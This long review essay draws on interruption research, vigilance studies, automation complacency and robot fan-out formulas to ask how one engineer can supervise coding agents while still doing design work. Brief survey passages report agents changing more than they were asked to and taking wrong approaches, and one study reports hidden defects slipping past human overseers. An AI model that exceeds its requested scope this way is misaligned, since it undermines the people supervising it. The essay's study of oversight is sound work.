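A breakpoint is a moment between two units of work, such as when the engineer has settled how refunds refer to invoice lines and hasn't yet started on tax. She has fewer unfinished details in mind then, so an interruption makes her forget less. Parnin cites experiments that estimated memory load from pupil size and found that interruptions were most disruptive at peak load. He also cites research in which programmers least wanted to be interrupted while they were editing (especially in several places at once), searching through code, or tracing how data moved through a program. Checking a refund against three other parts of a data model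 is much like tracing data through a program.

Breakpoints don't come often. Parnin reports that programmers often need at least seven minutes to move from high to low memory load. A random interruption will therefore often come at a bad time, and waiting for a better moment may take several minutes.

Office workers who sit close together seem to time their interruptions well. In the 2005 study by Mark and colleagues, interruptions cut short 63% of the stretches of work of people in adjoining cubicles, compared with 49% for people who sat apart from their team. Yet the stretches of people in adjoining cubicles lasted longer, at just under 12 minutes compared with just under 10. The researchers attribute this to neighbours hearing when somebody finishes a telephone call and holding their questions until then. They based this explanation on watching the offices and didn't test it separately.

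Like the distant colleague, an agent that sends a notification as soon as it has a question has no information about where the engineer is in her work, unless she uses a tool that times notifications. But a paused agent can usually wait seven minutes with little harm, unlike a colleague standing at her desk.

### Length, complexity and similarity

Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people while they solved the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi. Participants took longer to recover a goal the longer they had suspended it, as we would expect from the formula. They also took longer after a more complex interruption.

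In diaries collected for *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023), engineers reported that they could stay in flow, a state of absorbed and enjoyable concentration, through interruptions that were quick or easy to deal with. Longer shifts of focus and highly unrelated activities were the most likely to end it. On days when they experienced flow, it typically happened only once, most often in the morning. Parnin's records similarly showed that a programmer was likely to get just one uninterrupted two-hour session a day. A single question from an agent during that period could therefore disrupt an engineer's work more than ten questions in the afternoon.

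Longer and more complex interruptions are more disruptive, so supervising an agent carefully conflicts with keeping its interruptions minor. Someone designing a data model can approve a familiar command with her mind still mostly on the design. Working out what an unfamiliar script will do to the test database takes more time and thought, but that is when her judgement is useful. If she approves every request without thinking, she can stay focused on the design, but she is no longer supervising the agent carefully.

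The evidence is mixed on whether interruptions are less disruptive when they relate to the current task. The office workers in the 2005 study considered interruptions about their current work helpful and those about other work disruptive. But in the email experiment, related questions were as disruptive as unrelated ones, and Mark and colleagues concluded that people may perceive a benefit that isn't there. They also cite earlier experiments in which interruptions that used similar mental processes to the main task were disruptive, and others in which interruptions that matched the task very closely helped.

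These results are easier to reconcile if we separate an interruption's usefulness from its resemblance to the task. The agent's question about refunded invoices may help the engineer with her data model. Reviewing six changed files in the refund code fills her mind with function names and test cases that resemble her design problem but don't help her solve it. On Altmann and Trafton's account, her notes about refunds would then remind her of both the review and the design problem, making them worse cues for resuming the design. None of these studies directly compared these two kinds of interruption.

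*Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) found that developers' work was disrupted more when they chose to switch tasks than when something external interrupted them. Most of the developers surveyed believed the reverse. The analysis was retrospective, and developers may have switched away from tasks that were already going badly, so the switching may not have caused the disruption. Still, an engineer who silences her agents' notifications but checks on them every ten minutes may be disrupting her own work.

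### What an agent's interruption might cost

Of these findings, the memory mechanism should carry over best to agents' requests during design work. Fading, competing goals and the need for cues are general features of memory that don't depend on whether a person or an agent asked the question. Timing, length and complexity should also have effects in the same direction. The measured times shouldn't carry over, because no study here timed how long somebody took to return to a design problem after an agent's request.

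That missing number can determine whether agents save time overall. In the earlier billing example, agents saved the engineer three hours a day and interrupted her 30 times for two minutes each. Suppose every interruption comes while she is designing. If she needs one minute to resume, she loses half an hour and keeps two and a half hours of the saving. At six minutes, she loses all three hours. At ten minutes, she loses five hours, so she would have had more time for the data model if she had fixed the bugs herself.

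The puzzle experiments suggest that resuming work could take under a minute after a quick approval, and Parnin's records suggest it could take ten minutes after a longer interruption. That difference could explain most of the disagreement about whether agents free time for design. The number of interruptions matters just as much. If the same hour of supervision came in two blocks, resuming work would take only half an hour in total, even at 15 minutes after each block.

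### When a break helps

Some interruptions improve the work. Setting a problem aside can make it easier to solve later, which psychologists call incubation. An analyst in the 2005 study by Mark and colleagues described thinking about a problem "in the background" while he did other things. The researchers suggest this may be one reason analysts and developers interrupt themselves so often.

Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis, *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (2009), found that taking a break from a problem helped overall. It helped most with tasks that ask for many different ideas, such as listing unusual uses for an object, and less with puzzles that have one hidden solution. People gained more if they had worked on the problem for longer before the break, and less if they spent the break on something mentally demanding.

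In *"Switching On" Creativity* (2017), Lu, Akinola and Mason had people work on two creative problems. Some switched between the problems once, at the halfway point, some switched whenever they liked, and others had to switch back and forth at set intervals. The last group did best, both at finding a single correct answer and at producing original ideas. The researchers think people get stuck on one approach without noticing, and a forced switch helps them move on from it.

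This fits the theory of fading goals. Altmann and Trafton regard the decay of a goal as useful because it stops people from persisting with the same thing indefinitely. People forget good ideas as well as bad ones, so whether a break helps depends on what they have in mind when it starts.

Suppose the engineer has spent an hour going back and forth between storing the agreed price on each invoice line and pointing to the current price in the catalogue. She knows the drawbacks of both well and has written them down. A break does little harm at this point, and she may come back and see a third option, such as keeping every old catalogue price as a dated record and pointing each invoice line to the relevant record.

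Now suppose she has chosen the third option and is checking it against a case where a customer switches plans mid-month, receives a partial refund and has moved to a region with a different tax rate. She has worked through two of the steps and written nothing down. She doesn't need a new idea, and if she is interrupted, she will lose those results and have to work them out again. If she forgets that she had found a conflict between the refund and the tax rate, she may not notice that anything is missing.

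Agents' requests also make poor incubation breaks. They arrive when an agent needs something, whether or not the engineer is stuck. A quick approval takes little thought, but it is probably too short a break to loosen a fixed idea. Reviewing six changed files takes long enough, but it requires the kind of demanding thought that reduced the benefit of incubation in Sio and Ormerod's analysis. Participants in Lu, Akinola and Mason's experiments switched between small, self-contained problems, so unlike the engineer, they didn't have to rebuild a billing system in their heads each time they returned. When the engineer is stuck, a walk would probably help her more than answering an agent's request.

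## Why is it hard to use the time while an agent runs?

Suppose the engineer asks her agent to fix partial refunds and goes back to the data model. Nothing interrupts her for the next minute, but she still has to remember the agent is running, decide when to check on it, and stay ready to step in if it has misread the task. She doesn't know whether it will need her in ten seconds or twenty minutes.

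*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent micro-wait" for a run of seconds to minutes that is too long to watch and too short for other serious work. The median wait in their experiment was a little over 70 seconds. If an engineer needs a minute to get back into her data model, a 76-second wait leaves her 16 seconds for design.

### What daily users do while they wait

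Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, four each in software engineering, design and research. Eleven used agents several times a day. The interviewers asked each person to describe their two or three most recent waits for an agent, which is a better guide to behaviour than asking what people usually do.

Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. Sometimes this worked, and one of them stopped an agent after noticing it was looking in the wrong folder. But mostly they couldn't follow the trace (the running text of the agent's reasoning and actions) and felt they were wasting time. One participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

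Most people also left at times. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven turned to their phones or social media, often for longer than they had intended. Some stayed and tried to plan their next step, but they had nowhere to write it down. A second chat had no record of the run, and a few people started another agent run just to gather the context again.

The time was hard to use in large part because nobody could tell how long a wait would last. One participant said a task might take five seconds or an hour. The researchers had a language model predict the length from the prompt and the early signs of the run, but its predictions were inaccurate and tended to be too long. The researchers suggest that agents branch and backtrack too much for the kind of forecasting that works for compiling a program.

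### Divided monitoring

When a colleague asks the engineer a question, she answers it and goes back to her work, and most of the disruption is the resumption lag described earlier. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving a running agent is different because there is no clean handover. The agent may finish, stall or ask for something at any moment, so the person has to keep track of it while doing something else, which they call divided monitoring. One participant described it as "your vigilance is everywhere".

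In Altmann and Trafton's terms, checking the agent is one more goal. If the engineer thinks of it often, it competes with the refund problem for her attention, but if she doesn't, she won't remember the agent until long after it has stopped.

Checking at fixed times makes this easier, but a finished agent sits idle until the next check. Suppose runs can end at any moment. A designer who checks every five minutes does so 36 times in a three-hour morning, and a finished agent sits idle for two and a half minutes on average. If she checks every 20 minutes, she checks only nine times, but the average idle time rises to ten minutes.

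She would get a notification when the agent finished or had a question, but not when it had misunderstood the refund rules and was changing the wrong files. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the three most common reasons for stepping in were all problems that wouldn't trigger a notification. Besides misunderstandings, 54% of developers stepped in because the agent had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they had asked for. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had learned not to leave an agent completely unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later in another.

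The evidence that monitoring an agent divides people's attention is so far mostly self-reported. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, six of the 16 participants described having to break off a side task to check on the agent. The experiment didn't measure how well participants thought about a second problem while monitoring the agent.

### The Sidecar experiment

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a browser extension that puts a second chat next to the agent's own. The second chat can draw on the conversation, the trace and the files the agent is producing, so a user can ask about the run without disturbing it. Sidecar also shows short suggestions below the chat. Some point out decisions the agent made that the user never specified, such as the formula a potluck planner uses to calculate how many dishes to prepare. Others offer directions to explore, such as tracking guests' allergies. Sidecar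 cannot change the agent's work, but the user can draft the next prompt there and send it when the run ends.

Sixteen people tried Sidecar. Eight generated short promotional videos, and eight built small web tools (a potluck planner and a browser game). Each person spent about 15 minutes on one task with Sidecar and about 15 on another without it, and the researchers varied the order. They encouraged participants to do whatever they normally would while waiting, as long as they kept the agent's page open.

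| Result | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention drifted from the task (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
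| Considered new alternatives (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All five rating differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked. Without Sidecar, one participant texted their partner, shopped for a gift, and went through work messages, email and a calendar. Ten of the 16 said they weren't quite happy with how they had spent the time waiting. With Sidecar, 14 typed in the side chat at least once, and six found a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working.

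Mental demand rose partly because participants thought more about their own task, which they welcomed, and partly because they had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's run. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead until new suggestions arrived while they were still following up the last one. Ratings of effort and time pressure also rose, but those increases were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

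The effect on switching is large, but the measure only tracked switches to other browser tabs, so a person looking at a phone with the agent's tab open counted as having stayed. The ratings are weaker evidence, because participants gave them after trying both versions and knew which one was new. Five mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement. Participants did not report a clearly better understanding of what the agent was doing, or a clearly better result. The comparison version also had no side chat, so having somewhere to write may have contributed more than the suggestions did.

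### Can people simply watch?

Watching the agent would at least keep the engineer's attention in one place, but people get worse at watching over time. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he had people watch a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and report an occasional double jump. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15.

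Much of the evidence suggests that people get worse at monitoring because it is demanding, not because they get bored and stop trying. Grier et al. (2003) say vigilance tasks impose a substantial mental workload and are often highly stressful, and link failures on them to declining mental resources rather than drowsiness. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) adds ultrasound measurements showing that blood flow in the brain changed as performance fell. People also reported feeling less engaged and more distressed, especially on harder tasks. But the explanation isn't settled. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss research suggesting that observers often become more reluctant to report a signal, which would lower their score even if they could see it as well as before.

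None of this explains what happens in a single micro-wait, because nobody's vigilance runs out in 76 seconds. Hemmerich and colleagues also distinguish vigilance, which they compare to driving down an empty highway, from the sustained attention a driver needs in city traffic. Watching a trace that scrolls constantly is more like driving in the city. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* adds that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and involve little work, which makes it risky to generalise from them to an office. The decrement is a better guide to watching a 45-minute run from start to finish. The finding that watching takes effort probably applies more widely, so spending half an hour reading a trace is unlikely to be restful.

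Watching the agent may still help developers understand the code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar application. They sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. The groups spent between 11% and 38% of their sessions monitoring the agent. Developers who explained their code well spent 16 percentage points more of the session monitoring than those who explained it poorly. The gap between developers whose code passed many tests and those whose code passed few was only 5.5 points, and it nearly disappeared when one participant was excluded.

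One developer who monitored for 12% of the session passed 112 of the 136 tests but admitted to not understanding the code at all. A study of ten people can't establish that watching produces understanding, and Qiao and colleagues warn that someone may leave a window open while looking elsewhere. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an engineer who ignores her agent while it works may get a working refund fix but have to learn how the fix works later if her data model depends on it.

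### Complacency when there is other work to do

An engineer who has watched a dozen good runs will probably watch the next one less closely. Researchers call it complacency when a person monitors an automated system less often than they should and misses failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

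Having other work makes this worse. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes divided attention across tasks as an underlying cause of errors in using automation. It suggests that busy operators may stop updating their view of how reliable a system is and rely on earlier judgements. This is a conjecture, since participants in its experiment had only one task, classifying vessels. If it is right, an engineer absorbed in her data model may supervise an agent based on how reliable it seemed last week.

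Checking a usually dependable agent less often is a sensible way for a supervisor to free time for design. But she also learns less about the agent, so she may not notice when her trust in it is out of date.

More checking doesn't necessarily help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The paper argues that people need help recognising when their evidence is too weak for the conclusion they are about to draw. It doesn't recommend constant vigilance, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

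### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulties in process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to make sure the automation is working. Drawing on the vigilance studies, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails.

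In the billing example, the engineer relies on tests written by a second agent to catch errors. If both agents wrongly assume that a refunded invoice still counts as paid, the tests will pass and the engineer won't be alerted.

Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions as it made them if the computer worked faster and considered more factors than the person could. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. The engineer does something similar if she works out the refund fix in her head to check the agent's work.

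Her most useful point for design work is that taking over a process requires a picture of its current state, which takes time to build. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind a set of predictions and decisions about its state, and some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. The engineer would need a similar picture of the agent's run to step in quickly. Maintaining it would take up the memory she needs for her data model, but if she lets it go, she will have to rebuild it when the agent gets stuck.

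Agents are easier to handle than aircraft in this respect because the engineer can usually stop one and take her time. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution wherever stopping is simple and cheap. As long as the agent has no access to the live billing system, a slow takeover will delay the engineer rather than cause an accident. She still has what Bainbridge considered one of the worst kinds of job, a boring one with a lot of responsibility, but only while she sits watching the agent.

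### Waits as rest or thinking time

A wait could also be a break. Pu and colleagues cite research in which people spent about 60% of their everyday waiting time on leisure, and other studies suggesting that very short breaks can support well-being. One of their interviewees said not every gap needs filling. Participants said they regretted shopping and texting, but their regrets aren't strong evidence against taking breaks, because they had just used a tool designed to fill the time.

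Whether a break restores attention depends partly on why attention declined. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast theories that blame the vigilance decrement on too much demand with theories that blame it on monotony. An engineer worn down by demand needs to stop monitoring for a while, whereas a bored one needs something more interesting to do. Half-watching an agent while scrolling through her phone seems a poor remedy for either. She will rest more during a wait if she can leave the agent alone until it finishes.

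Thinking about the agent's task during waits is more promising for design, but only if that task is part of the design problem. Suppose the agent is building a prototype of the data model. While it runs, the engineer can consider what happens when a customer switches plans mid-month, with everything she needs already in mind. If the agent is fixing an unrelated refund bug, a side chat about the run will keep her thinking about the bug. Sidecar reduced switching by keeping people on the agent's task. It wasn't meant to help them design something else, and the experiment didn't test that.

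While the agent generated a restaurant video, two participants without Sidecar opened a second agent to brainstorm a name or a logo. These were small tasks within the same project and needed little context. The engineer could keep a list of similar questions about her data model, such as what to call a partially refunded invoice, though few of its hard problems could be handled this way.

Filling every wait also increases mental demand, which doubled on the scale used in the Sidecar experiment. Each participant used the tool for only about 15 minutes, but over a full day, the extra thinking might leave someone with less energy for the work that follows.

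### Faster and longer runs

Faster agents could remove some micro-waits. Pu and colleagues cite long-standing guidelines that people keep their train of thought through a delay of about one second and start to lose attention after about ten. If the refund fix took five seconds, the engineer would stay focused on it until it was done.

But people may respond to faster agents by giving them bigger tasks. The median turn length in Claude Code hardly changed as new models came out. Pu and colleagues expect jobs that now take hours to shrink to minutes, which would create new micro-waits, each with more work to check at the end.

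Longer runs leave more time for design. If the engineer needs one minute to get back into the data model, a 45-minute run gives her 44 minutes to work on it. However, a mistake the agent makes in the fifth minute can then spread for 40 minutes before she sees it, and she will return knowing little about what the agent has done, so it is tempting to keep checking. If she checks every five minutes, even for a moment, and needs a minute to resume each time, she gets 36 minutes of design in four-minute pieces. If she needs five minutes to resume, she has no time left for design.

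## How many agents can one person supervise, and how much time is left?

An agent that runs for twelve minutes without the engineer leaves her time for other agents, so she could start several more while one works on the refund fix. About twenty years ago, robotics researchers who wanted one person to operate several robots worked out a formula for the largest number that person can keep busy. The formula also applies to agents, but if the engineer runs the maximum number, she has no time left for the data model. Her design work depends on how much of the hour remains when she runs fewer, and on how many separate blocks that time is split into.

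### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs a person. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to serve it. Suppose each of the engineer's agents runs for 12 minutes and then needs her for 3. While one agent runs, she has time to serve four others, so she can keep five busy in all. This number is the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 12 / 3 + 1 = 5

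*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the "plus one" as the original robot, whose neglect time the person is using.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same number with a calculation that also shows how much time is left for design. They call the share of a person's time that one robot takes its attention demand. For each of the engineer's agents, that is 3 minutes in every 15, or 20%, and the other 80% is free time. Fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand, which gives five agents, and together they take the whole hour. Olsen and Goodrich valued free time for the other work it allows, such as looking for disaster victims while steering a robot. The engineer can use hers to work on her data model.

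Neglect time depends on the standard the engineer sets. Crandall and colleagues define it as the expected time before a robot's performance drops below a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold shortens it. If she wants to catch any misunderstanding within five minutes, and each visit still takes three minutes, her fan-out drops from 5 to about 2.7.

Longer runs don't always help either. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. The robot might work alone for a long time, but writing its instructions could take so much effort that the operator would have to give it more attention overall. Similarly, an engineer who spends an hour specifying a 90-minute run gives that agent 40% of her time, twice as much as before, although she may spend some of that hour on design.

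For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues replace the single number with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to serve all the others. An agent that can be left alone for only two minutes fails this test if even one other agent needs three minutes of the engineer's attention.

### What happened with simulated robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze, using 18 simulated robots each. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any time. It was 1.46 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with robots that planned a way around them. The planning robots reached 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the machine, so an engineer who can run five agents on well-tested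 code may manage only two on refunds.

Motivation mattered too. In earlier trials without races, some participants ran fewer robots than they could easily have handled.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone in a maze until it stopped. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because people redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end and gave shorter goals to robots they didn't trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the fan-out formula by separating how long a robot can operate alone from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. Goodrich, who helped develop the original formula,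 co-wrote the paper. If the same holds for coding agents, an agent's ability to run alone for 45 minutes does little to increase how many agents an engineer can supervise if the engineer expects trouble after five.

Supervising more robots can also make each interaction harder. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, assessing its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into a command. They thought assessing the situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, and that it would take more effort as the number of robots grew. Olsen and Wood's results partly support this. When they slowed the bouncing robots so that people could run more of them, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, and the effort per interaction rose by nearly 40%. They calculated that effort from their other measurements because they couldn't observe when somebody was thinking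 about a robot.

Crandall and colleagues tested whether a model based on measurements from one group of people could predict how another group would manage three robots. The predictions were close except in complex mazes with the simpler controls, where people finished faster than predicted. These people had stationed the robots in different regions and ignored any robot with no target nearby. In some of these cases, the model had predicted that two robots would do as well as three. An engineer with too many agents might likewise leave some idle, and the number of open sessions would then overstate how many she was supervising.

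One way around the limit is to command several robots as a group. Perkins (2025) found in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that group commands allowed larger teams but made it harder to see and direct individual robots.

### Queues and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that a person notices every call at once and is free to answer it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting. Some of this is queueing, when two drones need help together. The rest comes from lost awareness, when a drone needs help and the operator hasn't realised it. Both go into the formula as extra interaction time:

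fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the engineer's agents waits three minutes before she turns to it, her fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. The researchers also compared four levels of computer assistance, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

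Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with a drone's problem and 35 seconds for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the type of assistance, with the smallest drop for the most automated system.

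Assistance could also make things worse. One version highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested schedule changes. Its users fixated on improving the schedule, overlooked drones that needed attention, and let long queues build up. A dashboard that prompts an engineer to keep optimising her agents' workload might have a similar effect.

These results come from three people per type of assistance, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising them to other fields. The exact percentages shouldn't carry over to coding agents, but the importance of lost awareness might, because the researchers counted it only when the operator was doing nothing else. If idle operators miss problems with the four drones in front of them, an engineer absorbed in refund rules is unlikely to do better at noticing an agent's problem.

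The revised formula also counts every minute of waiting as lost capacity. That makes sense for a drone circling over enemy defences, but a paused coding agent can usually wait while the engineer finishes a thought about the data model.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would take 60% of the engineer's time, which is under that limit, but four would exceed it. The limit covers all of an operator's work, however, so an engineer who returns to her data model whenever she isn't supervising is busy the whole time, even with one agent.

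### How much design time is left

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Each agent still runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the engineer's attention, so it interrupts four times an hour. Suppose the engineer needs two minutes to return to the data model after each interruption.

Supervising one agent takes 12 minutes an hour and leaves the supervisor four gaps of 12 minutes. She needs two minutes in each gap to resume her own work, so she has 40 useful minutes. Supervising two agents takes 24 minutes and leaves 36. If the agents' calls come at even intervals, those 36 minutes are split into eight gaps of 4.5 minutes, and only 20 minutes are useful.

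She can do better by serving the two agents back to back. She answers one for three minutes, then the other for three, and has nine minutes until the first needs her again. That gives her four 9-minute gaps, with 28 useful minutes in total. Once the runs are offset this way, neither agent has to wait for her.

| Agents | Minutes of supervision per hour | Minutes left | Useful design minutes, calls evenly spaced | Useful design minutes, calls back to back |
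|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents' calls are evenly spaced, the engineer has no time left for design at three agents rather than five. She still has 24 minutes an hour between calls, but they come in two-minute gaps, and she spends each gap working out where she left off.

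The result depends heavily on the resumption lag. If the lag is five minutes instead of two, she has 28 useful minutes left when supervising one agent. With two agents, she has 16 if she serves them back to back and none if their calls are evenly spaced.

One agent's 40 minutes also come in pieces of ten, which may be too short for the hardest parts of the data model.

### What random timing adds

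Real agents call at irregular times. If calls come independently and at random, the chance of getting none in a given period is e^−n, where n is the expected number of calls in that period. Two agents average eight calls an hour, or four per half hour, so the chance of a half hour without calls is e^−4, about 2%. With one agent, it is e^−2, about 14%.

Random variation can give the engineer more time for design. A standard queueing model describes one person serving several machines, with run lengths and service times that vary randomly around their averages. For two agents with the averages above, it gives about 26 useful minutes an hour, compared with 20 on the even schedule. This is because some calls arrive close together and she handles them in one interruption, which leaves longer gaps elsewhere.

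The drawback is that when a gap begins, she can't tell whether it will be long or short. She might get 15 quiet minutes and spend them on small questions because she expected an interruption after three. On a fixed schedule of back-to-back calls, she at least knows she has nine minutes.

### Where coding agents differ from robots

The illustration assumes every call takes three minutes, but coding agents' calls vary widely in length. The eight calls in an hour could be seven approvals of about 34 seconds each and one 20-minute review. The average would still be three minutes and the fan-out would still be 5. But during the long review, the other agent may finish and wait, and she will probably need more than two minutes to get back to the data model afterwards.

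Interaction time also tends to grow with neglect time, because an agent that works for longer usually produces more for her to check. If runs double to 24 minutes and reviews double to six, fan-out doesn't change. But two agents with evenly spaced calls interrupt her four times an hour instead of eight, and her useful minutes rise from 20 to 28.

Neglect time is harder to observe in a coding agent than in a simple robot. When a robot hits a rock and stops, the operator can see that it has stopped. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can also be moving quickly towards its target and into a dead end. Coding agents do this often enough to matter. If an agent misreads the refund rules two minutes into a task and runs for another ten, its useful neglect time was two minutes, but the engineer may record 12.

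The formula also assumes that robots don't depend on one another, but the engineer's agents share a codebase. If the bug-fixing agent changes how the system marks a refunded invoice, the agent writing tests may still be using the old rule. She then has to check one agent's work against the other's, which she wouldn't have to do with only one agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

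Finally, the operator of a search robot can mostly forget about an obstacle once the robot has passed it, but the engineer has to keep the refund fix in mind because it becomes part of the system that her data model has to fit. Responding to an agent quickly may keep it busy while her understanding of the system falls behind.

Some experienced developers describe this as their main limit. Gergely's *New trend*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, quotes the software engineer Simon Willison as saying that he can review and land only one significant change at a time, though he runs research and small maintenance tasks alongside it. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely that he had cut back on parallel agents because his mind could review only so much. The only people Gergely had heard of using parallel agents successfully were senior engineers, who often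 already follow several colleagues' work. In February, Willison (2026) reported that he had lost track of an entire feature, which he later recovered from his session logs. These are anecdotes from skilled enthusiasts, but they suggest that people can reach the limit of what they can remember and understand before they run out of time.

### How many agents people actually run

Most people run very few agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of Claude Code usage, covering more than seven million active minutes. It counted each session as one agent and recorded the largest number of sessions each user had active at the same time. That peak was one or two for 84% of users, three for 11.4%, and four or more for 4.7%.

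Because these figures are peaks, a user who ran three sessions at once for a few minutes in the month counts as a three-agent user. Running more than one session at once looks even rarer as a share of active time, at only 6.1%. Even users who had peaked at four or more sessions spent more than 80% of their active time with only one session running.

Jellyfish Research also sorted companies by how many sessions their users typically ran at peak. It placed 58.1% in a tier it describes as mostly running two agents in parallel, and 2.5% in the highest tier, which spent 14% of active time with several sessions running. The company figures are harder to interpret because the definitions include a tier for four to six agents, but the reported shares add up to 100% without it.

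Jellyfish Research suggests that users hit an "attention barrier" and can't meaningfully interact with more than one or two agents. That fits the arithmetic above, but Jellyfish's data don't measure attention, and several other explanations fit the same pattern.

Many of the users barely used the product. Those who never ran more than one session at once had a median of 0.7 active hours in the month and no commits (saved changes to code). For users who peaked at four or more, the medians were 32.5 active hours and 69.5 commits. People with less than an hour of use had little occasion to open a second session, let alone reach the limits of their attention.

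Short turns would also reduce the overlap between sessions. Suppose someone has two agents open, and each works for 45 seconds at a time, then waits three minutes for a reply. If the agents run independently and only working time counts as active, both will be active for about 11% of the time that at least one is. This user is supervising two agents all day, but the records would mostly show one active at a time.

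Cost could also limit how many agents people run. When a reader asked about technical limits, Jellyfish Research replied that it hadn't studied token budgets (limits on how much model output a user can pay for) as a constraint. In another article, it identifies running more agents in parallel as one cause of bills that some users can't sustain. Users may also have too few independent tasks to hand out or still be learning to work this way.

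The data also omit other companies' products, so someone running Claude Code alongside a competitor's agent appears to have one session. They don't show helper agents within a session either. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that when Claude Code worked on long coding tasks, several helpers were active at once for more than half of the run at the median. Omitting the helpers is a serious problem for measuring how much computing happens in parallel, but it matters less for supervision, because the main agent directs them and the engineer deals mostly with one session.

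Jellyfish Research found that people who ran more sessions at once also made more commits per hour, with a median of 2.3 for those who peaked at four or more sessions. This doesn't establish that the extra agents made them more productive. Heavy users may be better programmers, have work that divides easily, or commit smaller changes, and commit counts don't measure design.

There is a little more evidence that running several agents saves time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The transcripts came from seven of METR's technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, and running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures. METR regards these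 estimates as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, which it believes is substantially lower. The study covers only tasks people gave to the agent, so it can't show whether they made less progress on other work.

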